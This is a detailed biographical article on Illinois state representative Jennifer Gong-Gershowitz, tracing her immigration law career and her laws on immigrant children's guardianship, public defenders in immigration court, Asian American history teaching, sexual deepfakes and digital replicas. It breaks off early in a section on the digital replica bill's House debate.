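# Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz: from human rights lawyer to Illinois state representative

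## Legal career before politics, 1996 to 2018

Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who has represented the 17th District in the Illinois House of Representatives since January 2019. The district is in Chicago's northern suburbs, around Glenview, where she lives. She chairs the House Judiciary – Civil Committee, which handles bills on private lawsuits, liability and civil rights. Since early 2026 she has also chaired the House Democrats' working group on artificial intelligence. Before her election she practiced law, first at a large Chicago firm and much later at a suburban legal aid clinic. She represented immigrants who could not afford a lawyer at both.

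The Illinois House has 118 members. A member who files a bill becomes its chief sponsor and is responsible for steering it through. The Rules Committee, which controls the House's agenda, sends the bill to a committee that deals with its subject. If that committee approves it, the full House votes, and then the bill goes through much the same steps in the Senate with a chief sponsor there. The bill becomes a Public Act once both chambers have passed the same text and the governor has signed it. A bill that misses a deadline in the House goes back to the Rules Committee, where most such bills stall. The Illinois General Assembly's *Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz (D)* page listed twelve House bills on which she was chief sponsor in 2025. By early 2026, four had become Public Acts, seven had gone back to the Rules Committee on the same day in March, and one had passed the House and then stopped in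 the Senate.

### Family history and training

Gong-Gershowitz grew up in Oak Park, just west of Chicago. On her website, she says her Chinese grandparents' fight against deportation under the Chinese Exclusion Acts inspired her unpaid legal work. Those laws, in force from 1882 to 1943, kept out Chinese laborers but exempted groups such as merchants, teachers and students, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the Fight for Birthright Citizenship Reshaped Asian American Families*, and they left Chinese immigrants with no path to citizenship.

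The Chinese Mutual Aid Association's *Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz*, a profile for an award it gave her in 2023, says that the couple came in the 1920s and started a business and a family, and that the federal government tried and failed to deport them. The Chicago Tribune's *For Illinois House*, an editorial endorsing her, says only that they feared deportation. Neither gives a date for the attempt or explains how it failed.

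Gong-Gershowitz earned a journalism degree from Indiana University in 1991 and a law degree from Loyola University Chicago, where she studied from 1993 to 1996, according to Vote Smart, a database of politicians' records. Her parents had been active in the civil rights and women's movements. In Loyola's *History maker*, a December 2021 interview, she described law as a way to use professional skills for advocacy. She also said she had always wanted to be in a courtroom and that Loyola was known for producing trial lawyers.

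More than a decade later, in 2008–09, she studied at Northwestern University for her third degree, a master's in international human rights law for people who have already qualified in law. Her website biography describes her as the first American lawyer to earn it there.

Her published research from that time concerns forced marriage in war. The Special Court for Sierra Leone, which the United Nations and the Sierra Leonean government set up to try crimes from the country's civil war, had to decide what to call the practice of rebels taking women and girls as "wives." In the case against leaders of the Armed Forces Revolutionary Council, the military faction that seized power in 1997, the trial judges declined to recognize forced marriage as a new crime against humanity, but the appeal judges overruled them.

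Gong-Gershowitz (2009), in *Forced Marriage*, argued that the appeal judges were wrong. In her view, their reasoning distorted the line between forced marriage and sexual slavery, which was already a crime, and left later judges with a vague standard. She traced the problems this caused in the next major judgment, against leaders of the Revolutionary United Front, another rebel group. She did not dispute that the conduct was criminal, but instead of adding an ill-defined offense, she proposed defining sexual slavery clearly and broadly enough to cover a "forced conjugal association." Failing that, she suggested, courts could treat forced marriage as a reason for a heavier sentence in cases of sexual violence.

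### Winston & Strawn and the trafficking case

Gong-Gershowitz joined Winston & Strawn, a large corporate law firm, straight from law school in 1996 and stayed until 2001. Her paid work was mostly corporate litigation. She told Loyola's interviewer that from her first year she also built up a pro bono practice representing unaccompanied immigrant children seeking asylum.

Lawyers at big firms often find such clients through a nonprofit that screens the cases and supports the volunteers. Gong-Gershowitz got at least some of her cases through the National Immigrant Justice Center, a Chicago legal organization that now works with 2,000 volunteer attorneys and serves nearly 10,000 immigrants a year, including thousands of unaccompanied children held in the Chicago area.

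The best-known claim about this period is that Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz "fought and won in federal court" for victims of child trafficking and forced marriage, according to her website biography. In announcing her first run for office, she said she had partnered with the National Immigrant Justice Center to represent such victims successfully. The Chinese Mutual Aid Association places the work in her Winston & Strawn years and adds that she pressed for changes in how courts treat vulnerable children.

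None of these accounts names a client, a judge or a year, and it is unclear whether she means one case or several. No court record or independent report of a win is easy to find, so the claim rests on her own word. A record might be missing for innocent reasons, since federal rules keep asylum files confidential and courts often shield the names of children. "Federal court" is also a loose phrase. Immigration judges work for the Department of Justice, outside the ordinary federal courts, but a lawyer telling voters about a win before one of them might well use the same phrase.

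The law on forced marriage was still unsettled in the mid-2000s, and a lawyer arguing for a girl fleeing one in the late 1990s had even less to rely on. In 2006, in a New York case that did not involve Gong-Gershowitz, a federal appeals court held that Hong Ying Gao, a Chinese woman who had refused to marry the man her parents chose for her, could qualify as a refugee. The government took the case to the Supreme Court in the Department of Justice's *Gonzales v. Gao* petition, and in 2007 the justices set the ruling aside and sent the case back.

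### The law her clients faced

The National Immigrant Justice Center's summary of federal law defines an unaccompanied child as someone who enters the United States under the age of 18, without lawful status and without a parent or legal guardian. The statute is slightly broader. For example, a child whose mother lives in Chicago still counts as unaccompanied if the mother is not available to provide care and custody.

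Congress wrote that definition in 2002, after Gong-Gershowitz had left the firm. When she represented children there, a single agency, the Immigration and Naturalization Service, both detained them and argued for their deportation. The 2002 law moved the care of such children to the Office of Refugee Resettlement, part of the federal health department. The office houses them until it can release them to a sponsor, usually a relative, while their immigration cases continue. Loyola University Chicago's *Unaccompanied Immigrant Child and Family Sponsor Community Service*, using federal figures from 2018, counted 1,568 children placed with sponsors in Illinois in the period it covered.

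A child in this position has two main ways to stay, which depend on different facts. One is asylum, which requires the child to show past persecution, or a well-founded fear of it, because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. Children's cases rely mostly on the last of these grounds, which is also the most disputed. A boy whom a gang has threatened to kill may be in real danger and still lose because the judge considers him an ordinary crime victim, not a member of a protected group. Federal officials decide the whole claim. A child who wins can apply for permanent residence after a year.

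Special immigrant juvenile status, which Congress created in 1990, depends instead on what the child's parents did. The process starts in a state court, typically one that handles custody, guardianship or child welfare. The judge must place the child in someone's care or find that the child depends on the court. The judge must also find that the child cannot reunite with one or both parents because of abuse, neglect or abandonment, and that returning to the home country would not be in the child's best interest. The child then uses these findings to petition the federal immigration agency for the status. Approval lets the child apply for permanent residence, often after a long wait for a visa. A child who gains residence this way can never sponsor a parent for it, even a parent who did nothing wrong.

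The rule was narrower when she worked at Winston & Strawn, because a child had to be eligible for long-term foster care. Congress dropped that condition in 2008. Because the route begins before a state judge, state legislators can make it easier or harder to use. One of the first two bills Gong-Gershowitz passed, in 2019, dealt with this route.

Few children could work out on their own which route fits them, let alone gather the evidence. The government has its own attorney in immigration court, but no one else there has a right to a lawyer at the government's expense. The reason goes back to 1893, during the exclusion era, when three Chinese laborers challenged their deportation and the Supreme Court ruled against them on the ground that deportation is not punishment for a crime. Immigration cases have counted as civil ever since, and the constitutional guarantee of a lawyer covers criminal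 prosecutions. The immigration statute lets people bring a lawyer if the government does not have to pay, and it makes no exception for children.

In 2019 a federal appeals court in California ruled for a Honduran boy who had appeared without a lawyer, because the immigration judge should have told him that he might qualify for special immigrant juvenile status. The court did not decide whether children in immigration court must be given a lawyer.

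The federal government does pay for lawyers for some unaccompanied immigrant children. A 2008 law requires the health department to arrange counsel for them as far as practicable, and Congress has funded that work. But the program is easier to cut than a legal right to counsel would be. In spring 2025 the Trump administration stopped the work, and a federal judge in California temporarily ordered it to restore legal aid to 26,000 children, according to the Young Center, a national nonprofit for immigrant children. Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz says on her campaign site that no one should face deportation proceedings alone because they can't afford a lawyer.

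### The task force and the legal aid clinic

Before her first campaign, Gong-Gershowitz helped found the Illinois Unaccompanied Children's Task Force and became its co-chair. Her biographies do not say when it was founded, and nearly everything known about it comes from her. According to her candidacy announcement, it brought immigration advocates and law enforcement together to protect children. In a 2024 Daily Herald candidate questionnaire, *Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz*, she wrote that she had "pioneered" the use of volunteer social workers as guardians ad litem, so that no child would go through the immigration system alone.

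A guardian ad litem is a person appointed to look after a child's best interests in a legal case. A lawyer argues for what the client wants, but a frightened ten-year-old may want something dangerous, such as returning to an abusive home. The guardian can argue for the child's safety instead.

It is hard to judge how new this was. In a court brief, the Young Center (2025) described itself as having served in a similar role, as an independent child advocate, by federal appointment since 2004. The task force may have come before or after that. The use of volunteer social workers could still have been her contribution, though Southern Illinois University Carbondale's *Simon Institute will host champion of Illinois’ Asian American history law* (2021), a notice for a public talk, uses more modest wording, that she "encouraged" it. None of these accounts gives the number of children who got a guardian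 this way.

Her next legal post was at the Highland Park–Highwood Legal Aid Clinic, in the suburbs north of Chicago, where she directed the immigration practice from 2016 to 2019, according to Vote Smart. The clinic is now called the North Suburban Legal Aid Clinic, and Indiana University Media School's *Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz* (2018), a note for alumni, lists it simply as Highwood. Sources also differ on her title. The General Assembly's page lists her as the clinic's former director, but her own website describes her as the first director of its immigration law practice, which is narrower and more likely to be correct.

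Fifteen years separate Gong-Gershowitz's time at the law firm from her work at the clinic, and there are few dated records of that period apart from her master's degree and the article. Lou Lang, a state representative who endorsed her first campaign, said the 2016 election result had sped her move from full-time motherhood to immigration advocacy. If Vote Smart's dates are right, she started at the clinic either before the election or in the last weeks of that year. The Chinese Mutual Aid Association instead describes the clinic as growing out of her trafficking cases. Both accounts can be true, but she did not work continuously in immigration law between those cases and the clinic.

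The clinic served people with low incomes in immigration, housing and domestic violence cases. As the first head of the immigration practice, Gong-Gershowitz set up its policies and procedures and built its capacity to take cases. Some were family petitions, in which a citizen or permanent resident asks the government to admit a relative. Others involved victims of serious crime, including domestic violence. Federal law offers some of these victims a visa if they help the police. It also lets the abused spouse of a citizen apply for residence without the abuser's cooperation, which matters because an abuser who controls a spouse's immigration papers can use them as a threat.

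She also worked with Dreamers, people who came to the country as children and have no lawful status. Many relied on a 2012 federal program that shielded them from deportation and let them work. In September 2017, while she was at the clinic, the Trump administration announced that it would end the program.

In that job she saw up close where the law failed domestic violence survivors, Dreamers and poor families, according to Strassberger's profile of newly elected members, *Introducing the new Jewish state representatives*. She was still running the practice when she won the Democratic primary for the 17th District in spring 2018.

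## The 2018 election and her laws on immigration, education and the courts

In 2018 the 17th District covered parts of Evanston, Glenview, Golf, Morton Grove, Northbrook, Skokie and Wilmette. Laura Fine, a Democrat, gave up the seat after three terms to run for the state Senate. The opening gave Gong-Gershowitz, who had spent years arguing cases, a chance to write laws. She told Loyola University Chicago that she had never planned to go into politics, but called it "a natural extension" of her earlier work.

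### The 2018 primary and later elections

Five Democrats ran in the primary on March 20, 2018. Gong-Gershowitz won with 7,800 of 21,305 votes, or 36.6%, which was 635 more than Candance Chow. Mary Rita Luecke came third with 3,526, followed by Alexandra Eidenberg with 1,812 and Pete Dagher with 1,002. Illinois holds no runoffs in these primaries, so she did not need a majority.

Few policies, if any, seem to have divided the five candidates. Less than two weeks before the vote, The Daily Northwestern, Northwestern University's student newspaper, described them as still trying to stand out from one another. The top two, Chow and Gong-Gershowitz, had different backgrounds. Chow was president of the District 65 school board and had worked in product strategy and consulting, according to Ballotpedia's *Candance Chow*. Gong-Gershowitz ran as a human rights lawyer who had seen how failed policies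 hurt her clients.

Fine endorsed her, as did U.S. Representative Brad Schneider and the Illinois Federation of Teachers. *Gong-Gershowitz wins crowded Democratic primary for 17th District state representative* (Kupfer, 2018) listed her main promises as a progressive income tax, stricter gun control, protection for Planned Parenthood's funding and a way for immigrant children to become citizens. State legislators have no power over citizenship, so she could change only the state's part of the process, which she did with one of her first laws.

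The primary was the closest race she has faced. In November 2018 she beat the Republican Peter Lee, who was also new to politics, with 69.2% of the vote. She won 67.6% in 2020 against a Republican and a Green candidate, and 71.4% in 2022 against the Republican Bradley Martin. The Daily Northwestern's *Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz projected to win Illinois District 17 state Rep. race* reported that Martin campaigned on public safety, school choice and the economy, and promised to repeal the state's recent overhaul of policing and detention. She won a fourth term in 2024.

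### Committee posts

Gong-Gershowitz became a committee chair in 2021, at the start of her second term. According to Illinois House Democrats, her party's caucus, she was the first chairwoman of the Immigration and Human Rights Committee, chosen for her experience as an immigration attorney. The same year, she became the first Asian American to chair Judiciary – Civil. The Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2021) shows that she reported that committee's decisions to the full House in April.

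In 2022 Gong-Gershowitz still chaired both the Immigration and Human Rights Committee and the Judiciary – Civil Committee, but she later gave up the first. By January 2026 the Illinois General Assembly listed Barbara Hernandez as chair of Immigration and Human Rights and Gong-Gershowitz as chair of Judiciary – Civil.

A chair runs the committee's hearings and decides which bills come up and in what order. The chair can quietly stop a bill by never bringing it up, so that it misses its deadline without anyone voting against it. A chair can also send a bill to a subcommittee for closer study. Judiciary – Civil has several subcommittees, including one for data privacy and emerging issues. But a chair can act only on bills that the Rules Committee sends, and has only one vote on each.

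### Guardians for children whose parents are deported

The first bill Gong-Gershowitz filed, House Bill 836, dealt with children whose parents are detained or deported by immigration officers. Her caucus said she drew on her experience as a human rights attorney. According to the Illinois House Democrats' *Gong-Gershowitz Moves First Bill Out of Committee, Protecting Children of Undocumented Immigrants* (2019), the problem was that many immigrant parents could not afford to arrange a guardian under the existing law.

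Illinois already let parents appoint a short-term guardian without going to court, by signing a form in front of two witnesses. But the appointment could usually last no more than 365 days, and a parent who was detained or in another country might be unable to sign a new form.

The 2019 law, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB0836*, lets the guardian renew the appointment for another 365 days if the parent is still away. It also created a legal category, "administrative separation," which covers a parent's arrest, detention or deportation in immigration enforcement, as well as official notice that a parent will soon be unable to care for the child. A parent who fears arrest can sign the form in advance and tick a box so that the guardian's powers begin only when the separation does.

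The law also gave judges more power to appoint a guardian when a family has made no such plan. An Illinois court usually cannot appoint one if a parent is able to care for the child, unless that parent agrees or fails to object. Now it can also do so if the separation prevents the parent from consenting and the person seeking guardianship explains this in a sworn statement. Without a guardian, a child left with an aunt or a neighbor may have no one who can enroll them in school or approve medical treatment.

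The bill passed the House 89–19 and the Senate 56–0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 23, 2019. In NPR Illinois' *New Laws Will Protect Undocumented Immigrant Youth* (2019), Gong-Gershowitz said the law might not stop the detention and deportation of every parent but would give families "peace of mind."

### State court findings for abused and abandoned children

On the same day, Pritzker signed her House Bill 1553, which concerned special immigrant juvenile status. This is a federal route to residence that starts in a state court. The National Immigrant Justice Center, which had once given her cases of unaccompanied children, welcomed both bills. Its director, Mary Meg McCarthy, said they would make complicated procedures fairer and easier to use, according to Hancock, a reporter for Capitol News Illinois.

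Eleven years after Congress dropped the long-term foster care condition, the Illinois statute on these findings still imposed it. The statute also covered only children who were already wards of a juvenile court, so a boy living safely with his uncle, with no child welfare case, had no obvious court to go to.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 101-0121* removed the foster care condition and let other courts make the findings in cases about guardianship, adoption, parentage, custody or protection from domestic violence. The judge must issue the order if the evidence supports the findings. The child's own written declaration can be enough, which helps children whose only witnesses are in another country. In most of these cases, the law also keeps information about the family's immigration status confidential.

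Only the federal immigration agency can grant special immigrant juvenile status, but some reports overstated the law's effect. The Daily Herald's *Gov. Pritzker signs laws aimed at protecting immigrant youth* (2019), for example, said that the law let state courts grant that status.

Two later laws filled gaps in this one. The first, Senate Bill 1797, put it into effect immediately on November 25, 2019, so that children who needed findings did not have to wait (The Lansing Journal, *Gov. Pritzker signs legislation to accelerate implementation of law protecting immigrant youth*, 2019). Gong-Gershowitz handled that bill in the House.

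The other gap was between the federal and state age limits. Federal law accepts petitions from unmarried people under 21, but guardianship of a minor in Illinois normally ends at 18, and without a guardianship case a young person could lose access to a state judge. Her House Bill 369, which became law on August 6, 2021, lets a court appoint a guardian for someone aged 18 to 20 who consents and is seeking the findings. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 102-0259* limits the guardian's powers, for example by barring medical decisions without the young person's express consent.

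### Public defenders in immigration court

Most people facing deportation are too old for special immigrant juvenile status, and they also have no right to a government-paid lawyer. Injustice Watch, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that nearly 70% of the more than 10,000 people with deportation cases at the Chicago Immigration Court had no lawyer in the fiscal year before Gong-Gershowitz passed her main bill on the subject.

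That bill was House Bill 2790, which she called Defenders for All and introduced in February 2021. Pritzker signed it in August, and it took effect on January 1, 2022. The law lets the Cook County Public Defender, whose lawyers normally represent people accused of crimes, also represent immigrants facing deportation. The county had already set aside $350,000 for an immigration unit, according to Block Club Chicago's *Public Defender's Office Now Can Represent Non-Citizens In Immigration Cases* (2021), but state law had left it unclear whether the office could take such cases into federal immigration court. In the governor's announcement, published by the State of Illinois, Gong-Gershowitz said the law was "very personal to me" as an immigration and human rights attorney.

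Studies of immigration courts in Chicago and New York found that people with lawyers were five to ten times more likely to avoid deportation. Lawyers probably do not account for all of that difference, since they tend to choose cases they can win, and people who have money or are not detained can find lawyers more easily. But the gap is large enough that representation probably matters.

The law allowed the county to provide lawyers but did not require it to provide one for everyone. In 2021, the immigration unit had money to hire two attorneys, while thousands of people had no lawyer. It planned to prioritize immigrants the public defender had already represented in a criminal case, because a criminal record makes deportation harder to fight.

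Gong-Gershowitz also passed a law in 2021 that requires the state's Department of Human Services to run a campaign telling immigrants about their rights. She said many people did not know that everyone in America has certain rights regardless of citizenship, CBS News reported.

Four years later she returned to the public defender law because it let the office take cases only in immigration courts inside Cook County, unless the county board gave it permission to go further. If officials held a Chicago resident in another state and moved the case there, that person could lose access to the office. In Illinois House Democrats' *Gong-Gershowitz Measure Strengthening Immigrants' Right to Legal Representation Signed into Law* (2025), she accused the Trump administration of avoiding due process and said that the place of a hearing should not decide whether a county resident has a lawyer.

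Her House Bill 2436 therefore lets the office represent Cook County residents wherever their immigration cases are. If the federal government moves a detainee, which the bill cannot prevent, the lawyer can keep the case. According to the release, lawyers would not have to travel because immigration hearings take place by video.

According to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB2436*, Gong-Gershowitz filed the bill on February 3, 2025, and three weeks later the Rules Committee sent it to the Immigration and Human Rights Committee. There she added a clause making it take effect immediately, and the committee approved it 8–4. The House passed it 68–41 in April and the Senate 37–19 in May. It became law on August 15.

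Her guardianship bill had passed the Senate in 2019 with no votes against it. Immigration had become more divisive by 2025, but it is also easier to support a guardian for a child than a publicly paid lawyer for an adult whom the government wants to deport.

### The TEAACH Act

Gong-Gershowitz's best-known law outside immigration is the Teaching Equitable Asian American Community History (TEAACH) Act, House Bill 376, which made Illinois the first state to require public schools to teach Asian American history. The civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice Chicago proposed the idea and led a coalition of more than 20 organizations behind the bill, according to its announcement, *Asian American History Curriculum Bill Introduced* (2021). Senator Ram Villivalam sponsored the bill in the Senate, as he had her guardianship bill.

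Since the 2022–23 school year, every public elementary school and high school has had to teach a unit on Asian American history. The unit must cover Asian Americans in Illinois and the Midwest, their part in advancing civil rights since the 19th century, and their contributions to fields such as government, the arts and science. According to LegiScan's *Votes*, a page from a bill-tracking service, history classes must also cover the wrongful incarceration of Japanese Americans during World War II and the service of the Army's 100th Infantry Battalion and 442nd Regimental Combat Team.

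Gong-Gershowitz gave two reasons for the law. Anti-Asian hatred had risen during the COVID-19 pandemic, partly, she said, because of ignorance, and schools left Asian Americans out of the history they taught. She told Hancock (2021), in *New law requires public schools to teach Asian American history*, that she first learned about the Chinese Exclusion Act in law school. Her grandparents had hidden what it did to them because they thought talking about discrimination would hold back their children.

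The second argument is easier to support than the first. A school can teach history that it used to leave out, but it is harder to show that one unit makes students less prejudiced, and Illinois has published no test of whether it does.

The House passed the bill 98–13 in April 2021, and the Senate passed it unanimously the next month, according to Illinois Newsroom's *Illinois Bill Requiring Asian American History Education to Address Hate, Discrimination*. Only one of its 78 sponsors was a Republican, but at least 25 Republicans must have voted for it in the House, where Democrats held 73 seats. Pritzker signed it on July 9 at a high school in Skokie.

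The 13 opponents' reasons are hard to find. A common objection to such laws is that the state should not dictate what local schools teach, but the TEAACH Act leaves most of those choices to the schools. The Illinois State Board of Education's *TEAACH Act Fact Sheet* (2022) says each district controls its own curriculum and teaching methods.

That freedom has led to a different complaint from supporters of the law. In The Daily Northwestern's *In its second year, TEAACH Act faces implementation challenges at ETHS* (2024), teachers and students at Evanston Township High School described slow and uneven progress. The act does not define a "unit," so a school could spend a few weeks on the subject or very little time. One student said her classes had yet to give Asian American history real attention. Patricia Delacruz, an English teacher, called the subject essential but said having a policy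 did not mean it was being taught.

Teachers also had to cover history that many had never studied. Asian Americans Advancing Justice Chicago had trained more than 2,000 educators in two-hour workshops by early 2024, but its director called that a "small fraction" of the state's teachers. The Evanston school did not require the workshops. Some schools may not have known about the law. EdSurge's *What Does It Take to Put Inclusive Curriculum Legislation Into Practice?* (2023) reported that a working group had to contact schools and districts to make sure they knew about it and had a plan.

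The state has done little to enforce the requirement. Its main check was a question about the unit in the annual survey of schools for the first three years, according to WTTW's *Asian American History Requirement Starts in Illinois Public Schools*. Supporters hoped that parents and students would press their own schools to comply. The Evanston interviews come from a single school and cannot show what happened statewide, but they suggest that even a school with willing teachers, in a town partly inside Gong-Gershowitz's district, found the law difficult to carry out.

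### Other bills

Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz says on her campaign site that she also introduced and passed the Firearm Industry Responsibility Act, which holds gun makers accountable for how they market their products. In 2022 she passed House Bill 4605, which gives people who face discrimination while looking for housing the right to a jury trial, according to Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz*. Her House Bill 3359, a 2025 law, deals with peremptory challenges, which let lawyers reject possible jurors without giving a reason. House Bill 3110, on "crime-free housing" ordinances, failed that year and went back to the Rules Committee in March. These ordinances are local rules that can push landlords to evict tenants over alleged crimes. House Bill 1600 would stop restaurants from handing out single-use plastic foodware unless customers ask for it. Her caucus announced in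 a headline that the bill "enacts" limits on plastic waste, but it had passed only the House and was still waiting in the Senate in January 2026.

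## Laws on sexual deepfakes and digital replicas, 2023 to 2025

Gong-Gershowitz began working on artificial intelligence through civil law, which lets one private person sue another for money or a court order. Between 2023 and 2025 she was chief sponsor of four House bills of this kind that became law. All four went through Judiciary – Civil, the committee she chairs. The first dealt with fake sexual images, and the others with computer-made copies of a person's voice or appearance.

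### Sexual deepfakes

A digital forgery, or deepfake, is an image, video or recording that someone has altered or generated to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. In February 2023 Gong-Gershowitz filed House Bill 2123, the Digital Forgeries Act. The first version, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB2123* (2023), covered audio as well as pictures and was not limited to sexual material. A victim could have sued anyone who knowingly distributed a forgery, or who made or ordered one intending to distribute it. The victim would have had to show that the defendant meant to cause harm, recklessly ignored the risk of it, or wanted to incite violence or interfere with an official proceeding such as an election.

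She justified the bill by citing a growing pattern of abuse rather than a particular case. In Illinois House Democrats' *Gong-Gershowitz Calls on Illinois Senate to Pass Deepfake Digital Forgery Bill* (2023), she called sexual deepfakes "a form of sexual abuse" and cited an NBC News report that 96% of deepfakes were sexually explicit and featured women who had not consented. In WTTW News' *Illinois Bills Look to Crack Down on Deepfakes and Doxing*, she said such images damage a person's privacy, "sense of self" and ability to feel safe.

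In March, the House voted 109–0 for the broad version of House Bill 2123. The Senate then narrowed it to sexual images after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Illinois objected. *Victims of ‘deepfake porn’ and ‘doxing’ could have right to sue* (Schoonover and Adams, 2023) reported that the new text added fakes to a 2019 law that let people sue over the sharing of real sexual images. Mary Edly-Allen, the lawmaker behind the 2019 law, had since moved to the Senate, where she became chief sponsor of House Bill 2123 and of Gong-Gershowitz's three later bills on digital replicas.

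The Senate passed the narrower bill 56–0, and the House agreed to the changes 113–0, according to LegiScan's *IL HB2123* (2023). Governor Pritzker signed it on July 28, 2023, and it took effect on January 1, 2024. Gong-Gershowitz still calls it the Digital Forgeries Act, but that is not the enacted law's name. In February 2024 she refiled the broad version as the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4763* (2024).

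Under the *Civil Remedies for Nonconsensual Dissemination of Private Sexual Images Act* (Justia, 2023), the person shown in an image can sue if they are identifiable and have suffered harm, which can be emotional distress alone. The defendant must have intentionally shared or threatened to share the image without the person's consent. The defendant must also have known, or recklessly ignored the possibility, that the person had not consented, that the image was fake or private, and that the person could be identified. Labeling the image as fake is not a defense.

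The law applies only to defendants over 18, so a girl cannot use it against a 16-year-old classmate who passes a fake nude of her around school.

The law also does not cover a person who makes a sexual deepfake but neither shares it nor threatens to. Gong-Gershowitz's 2026 announcement, *Gong-Gershowitz Named Chair of AI Working Group, Pushes Accountability for Big Tech*, describes the law more broadly than it is written, saying it covers anyone who "creates or distributes" such an image.

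The amended law still used 2019 wording that protected a person whose *body* appeared in an image, but a typical sexual deepfake puts a real person's face on someone else's body. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0571* fixed this in December 2023, before the amended law took effect, by covering anyone whose "face or body" appears. It also defined a digitally altered sexual image as one that would look authentic to a reasonable person. Gong-Gershowitz took over as the bill's chief House sponsor that October.

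A victim who wins can recover the greater of her actual losses, including for emotional distress, or up to $10,000 from each defendant without having to prove an amount. She can also recover punitive damages and any money the defendant made from the image. The judge can award lawyers' fees and order the defendant to take the image down. Victims can sue under a pseudonym. They have two years to sue from when they discovered the sharing or should have discovered it. If the victim was a minor at the time, the two years start at adulthood.

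The ACLU's remaining worry, its spokesman Ed Yohnka told Schoonover and Adams, was that a judge could issue a temporary restraining order before deciding whether the defendant had broken the law. Such an order might silence someone whose speech turns out to be legal. But an image can spread through a school or workplace in hours, and damages a year later would not undo that, so the law would be much weaker without fast orders. The law exempts sharing that relates to a matter of public concern, but a fake does not qualify just because its subject is famous or it comes with a political message.

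House Bill 2123 also deleted a sentence that had protected websites from liability for what their users post. The deletion probably changed little, because a federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, blocks most such claims regardless of state law.

In 2024, Gong-Gershowitz sponsored a related criminal law in the House, House Bill 4623, which makes clear that the state's child pornography laws apply to AI-generated images and videos. In WGIL's *AI regulations aim to end racism in the workplace*, she said that even when no real child is involved, the material makes abuse seem normal, and that large amounts of it would make child trafficking harder for police to stop.

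### Digital replicas and the right of publicity

In February 2024 she filed House Bill 4875, which covers imitations even if they are not sexual or degrading, such as a new song in a famous singer's voice. It amends the Right of Publicity Act, in force since 1999. The right of publicity is a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity, including their name, voice and image. Under the act, a company needs a person's written consent to use these to sell a product, advertise or raise funds.

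The old act was poorly suited to voice cloning because it exempted portrayals of people in songs, films, books and plays, as long as the work was not itself an advertisement. That exemption protects biographers and impressionists, but someone who released a song in a cloned voice could also have claimed it. The new law keeps the old exemptions and adds a separate ban on certain digital replicas, with its own exemptions.

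The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0836* defines a digital replica as a newly created electronic representation of a real person's voice, image or likeness. It must be part of a sound recording or audiovisual work in which the person did not perform or appear, and a reasonable person must believe that it imitates that individual. The maker can use any technology, not only AI. A still picture probably does not count, because it is neither a sound recording nor an audiovisual work.

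Liability depends mostly on what the defendant knew. If a producer clones a singer's voice and posts a fake song online, knowing she did not agree, she can sue him. A fan who reposts the song because he thinks it is real is not liable. Someone who promotes the song after learning that it violates her rights may be liable for helping. A site that hosts the song is not liable if it did not know about the violation and did not willfully ignore the signs, or if it takes the song down quickly once it finds out. Internet and phone companies are liable only if they made the replica themselves.

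The producer would be liable even if he gave the song away, because the ban does not require a commercial purpose, as Workplace Privacy Report, a law firm's blog, points out. But he would not be liable under the ban for cloning her voice and keeping the result to himself, because the law applies to distribution, as with sexual deepfakes. Some descriptions overstate what the law bans. For example, the Recording Academy (2024), the music industry organization that awards the Grammys, wrote that the law makes it illegal to "produce" unauthorized replicas.

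The singer's record company can sue too, if it has an exclusive contract with her. *Illinois*, a reference page on right of publicity law, reprints the 1999 text that sets the remedies. A winner gets $1,000 or the total of her losses and the defendant's profits, whichever is greater. A court can add punitive damages if the violation was willful.

The ban does not apply to:

- news, public affairs and sports broadcasts, or political campaigns;
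- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody;
- other works of political, educational or news value, unless the maker intends to pass the replica off as an authentic recording and succeeds;
- documentaries, docudramas and similar portrayals of a person, unless a reasonable viewer would think the replica was authentic or that the person took part;
- advertisements for any of these.

The law does little about political deepfakes because its exemption for campaigns is broad. Gong-Gershowitz addressed them in a separate bill in 2026.

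The law also protects a person's identity and digital replica for 50 years after death. During that time, anyone who wants to use either commercially needs written consent from whoever holds the rights. People can leave these rights to anyone in a will. Otherwise the rights pass to a spouse, parents, children or grandchildren, and end if none of them are alive. The 50-year rule covers only people who died after the original act took effect on January 1, 1999.

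### Passing the bill

The Recording Academy says it helped write the bill. Two board members of its Chicago chapter, the entertainment lawyer Jeff Becker and the musician Dani Deahl, testified for the bill in March 2024. According to the Academy, Deahl told lawmakers that she had heard an AI copy of her voice "delivering messages I never endorsed."

The bill's opponents in March included the ACLU of Illinois and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, according to FastDemocracy (2024), a bill-tracking service. The House first passed the bill 79–24 on April 18, the day after academy members lobbied at the capitol. The Senate passed a revised version 58–0 in May, and the House accepted it 112–0, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 4875* (2024).

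The revisions explain much of that change. The bill as filed would have made people liable for helping with a violation if they had "reason to know" about it, but the final law requires actual knowledge. The Senate also added the exemptions for news, satire and documentaries. On the House floor, Gong-Gershowitz said that negotiations had removed all known opposition, and she thanked the ACLU, the Motion Picture Association and several technology and telecommunications groups.

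Pritzker signed the bill on August 9, 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2025. It does not apply to lawsuits filed before then. In her *Gong-Gershowitz Led Measure to Protect Creative Workers* (2024), Gong-Gershowitz said the law gave victims of a "new form of economic exploitation" a way to get compensation.

Tennessee passed the first such state law, the ELVIS Act, in March 2024. IPWatchdog's *Illinois Becomes Second State to Ban Unauthorized Digital Replicas* found that the two laws mostly match. One difference is that Tennessee's law also targets people who distribute software made mainly to copy voices or likenesses without permission, while the Illinois ban concerns the recordings themselves.

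### The Kendrick Lamar question

Dan Ugaste, a Republican from Geneva, was one of three members who voted against the bill in committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2024). But in the final House debate on May 24, he praised Gong-Gershowitz for her work on it and said that in six years he had never seen a sponsor so willing to hear everyone out.

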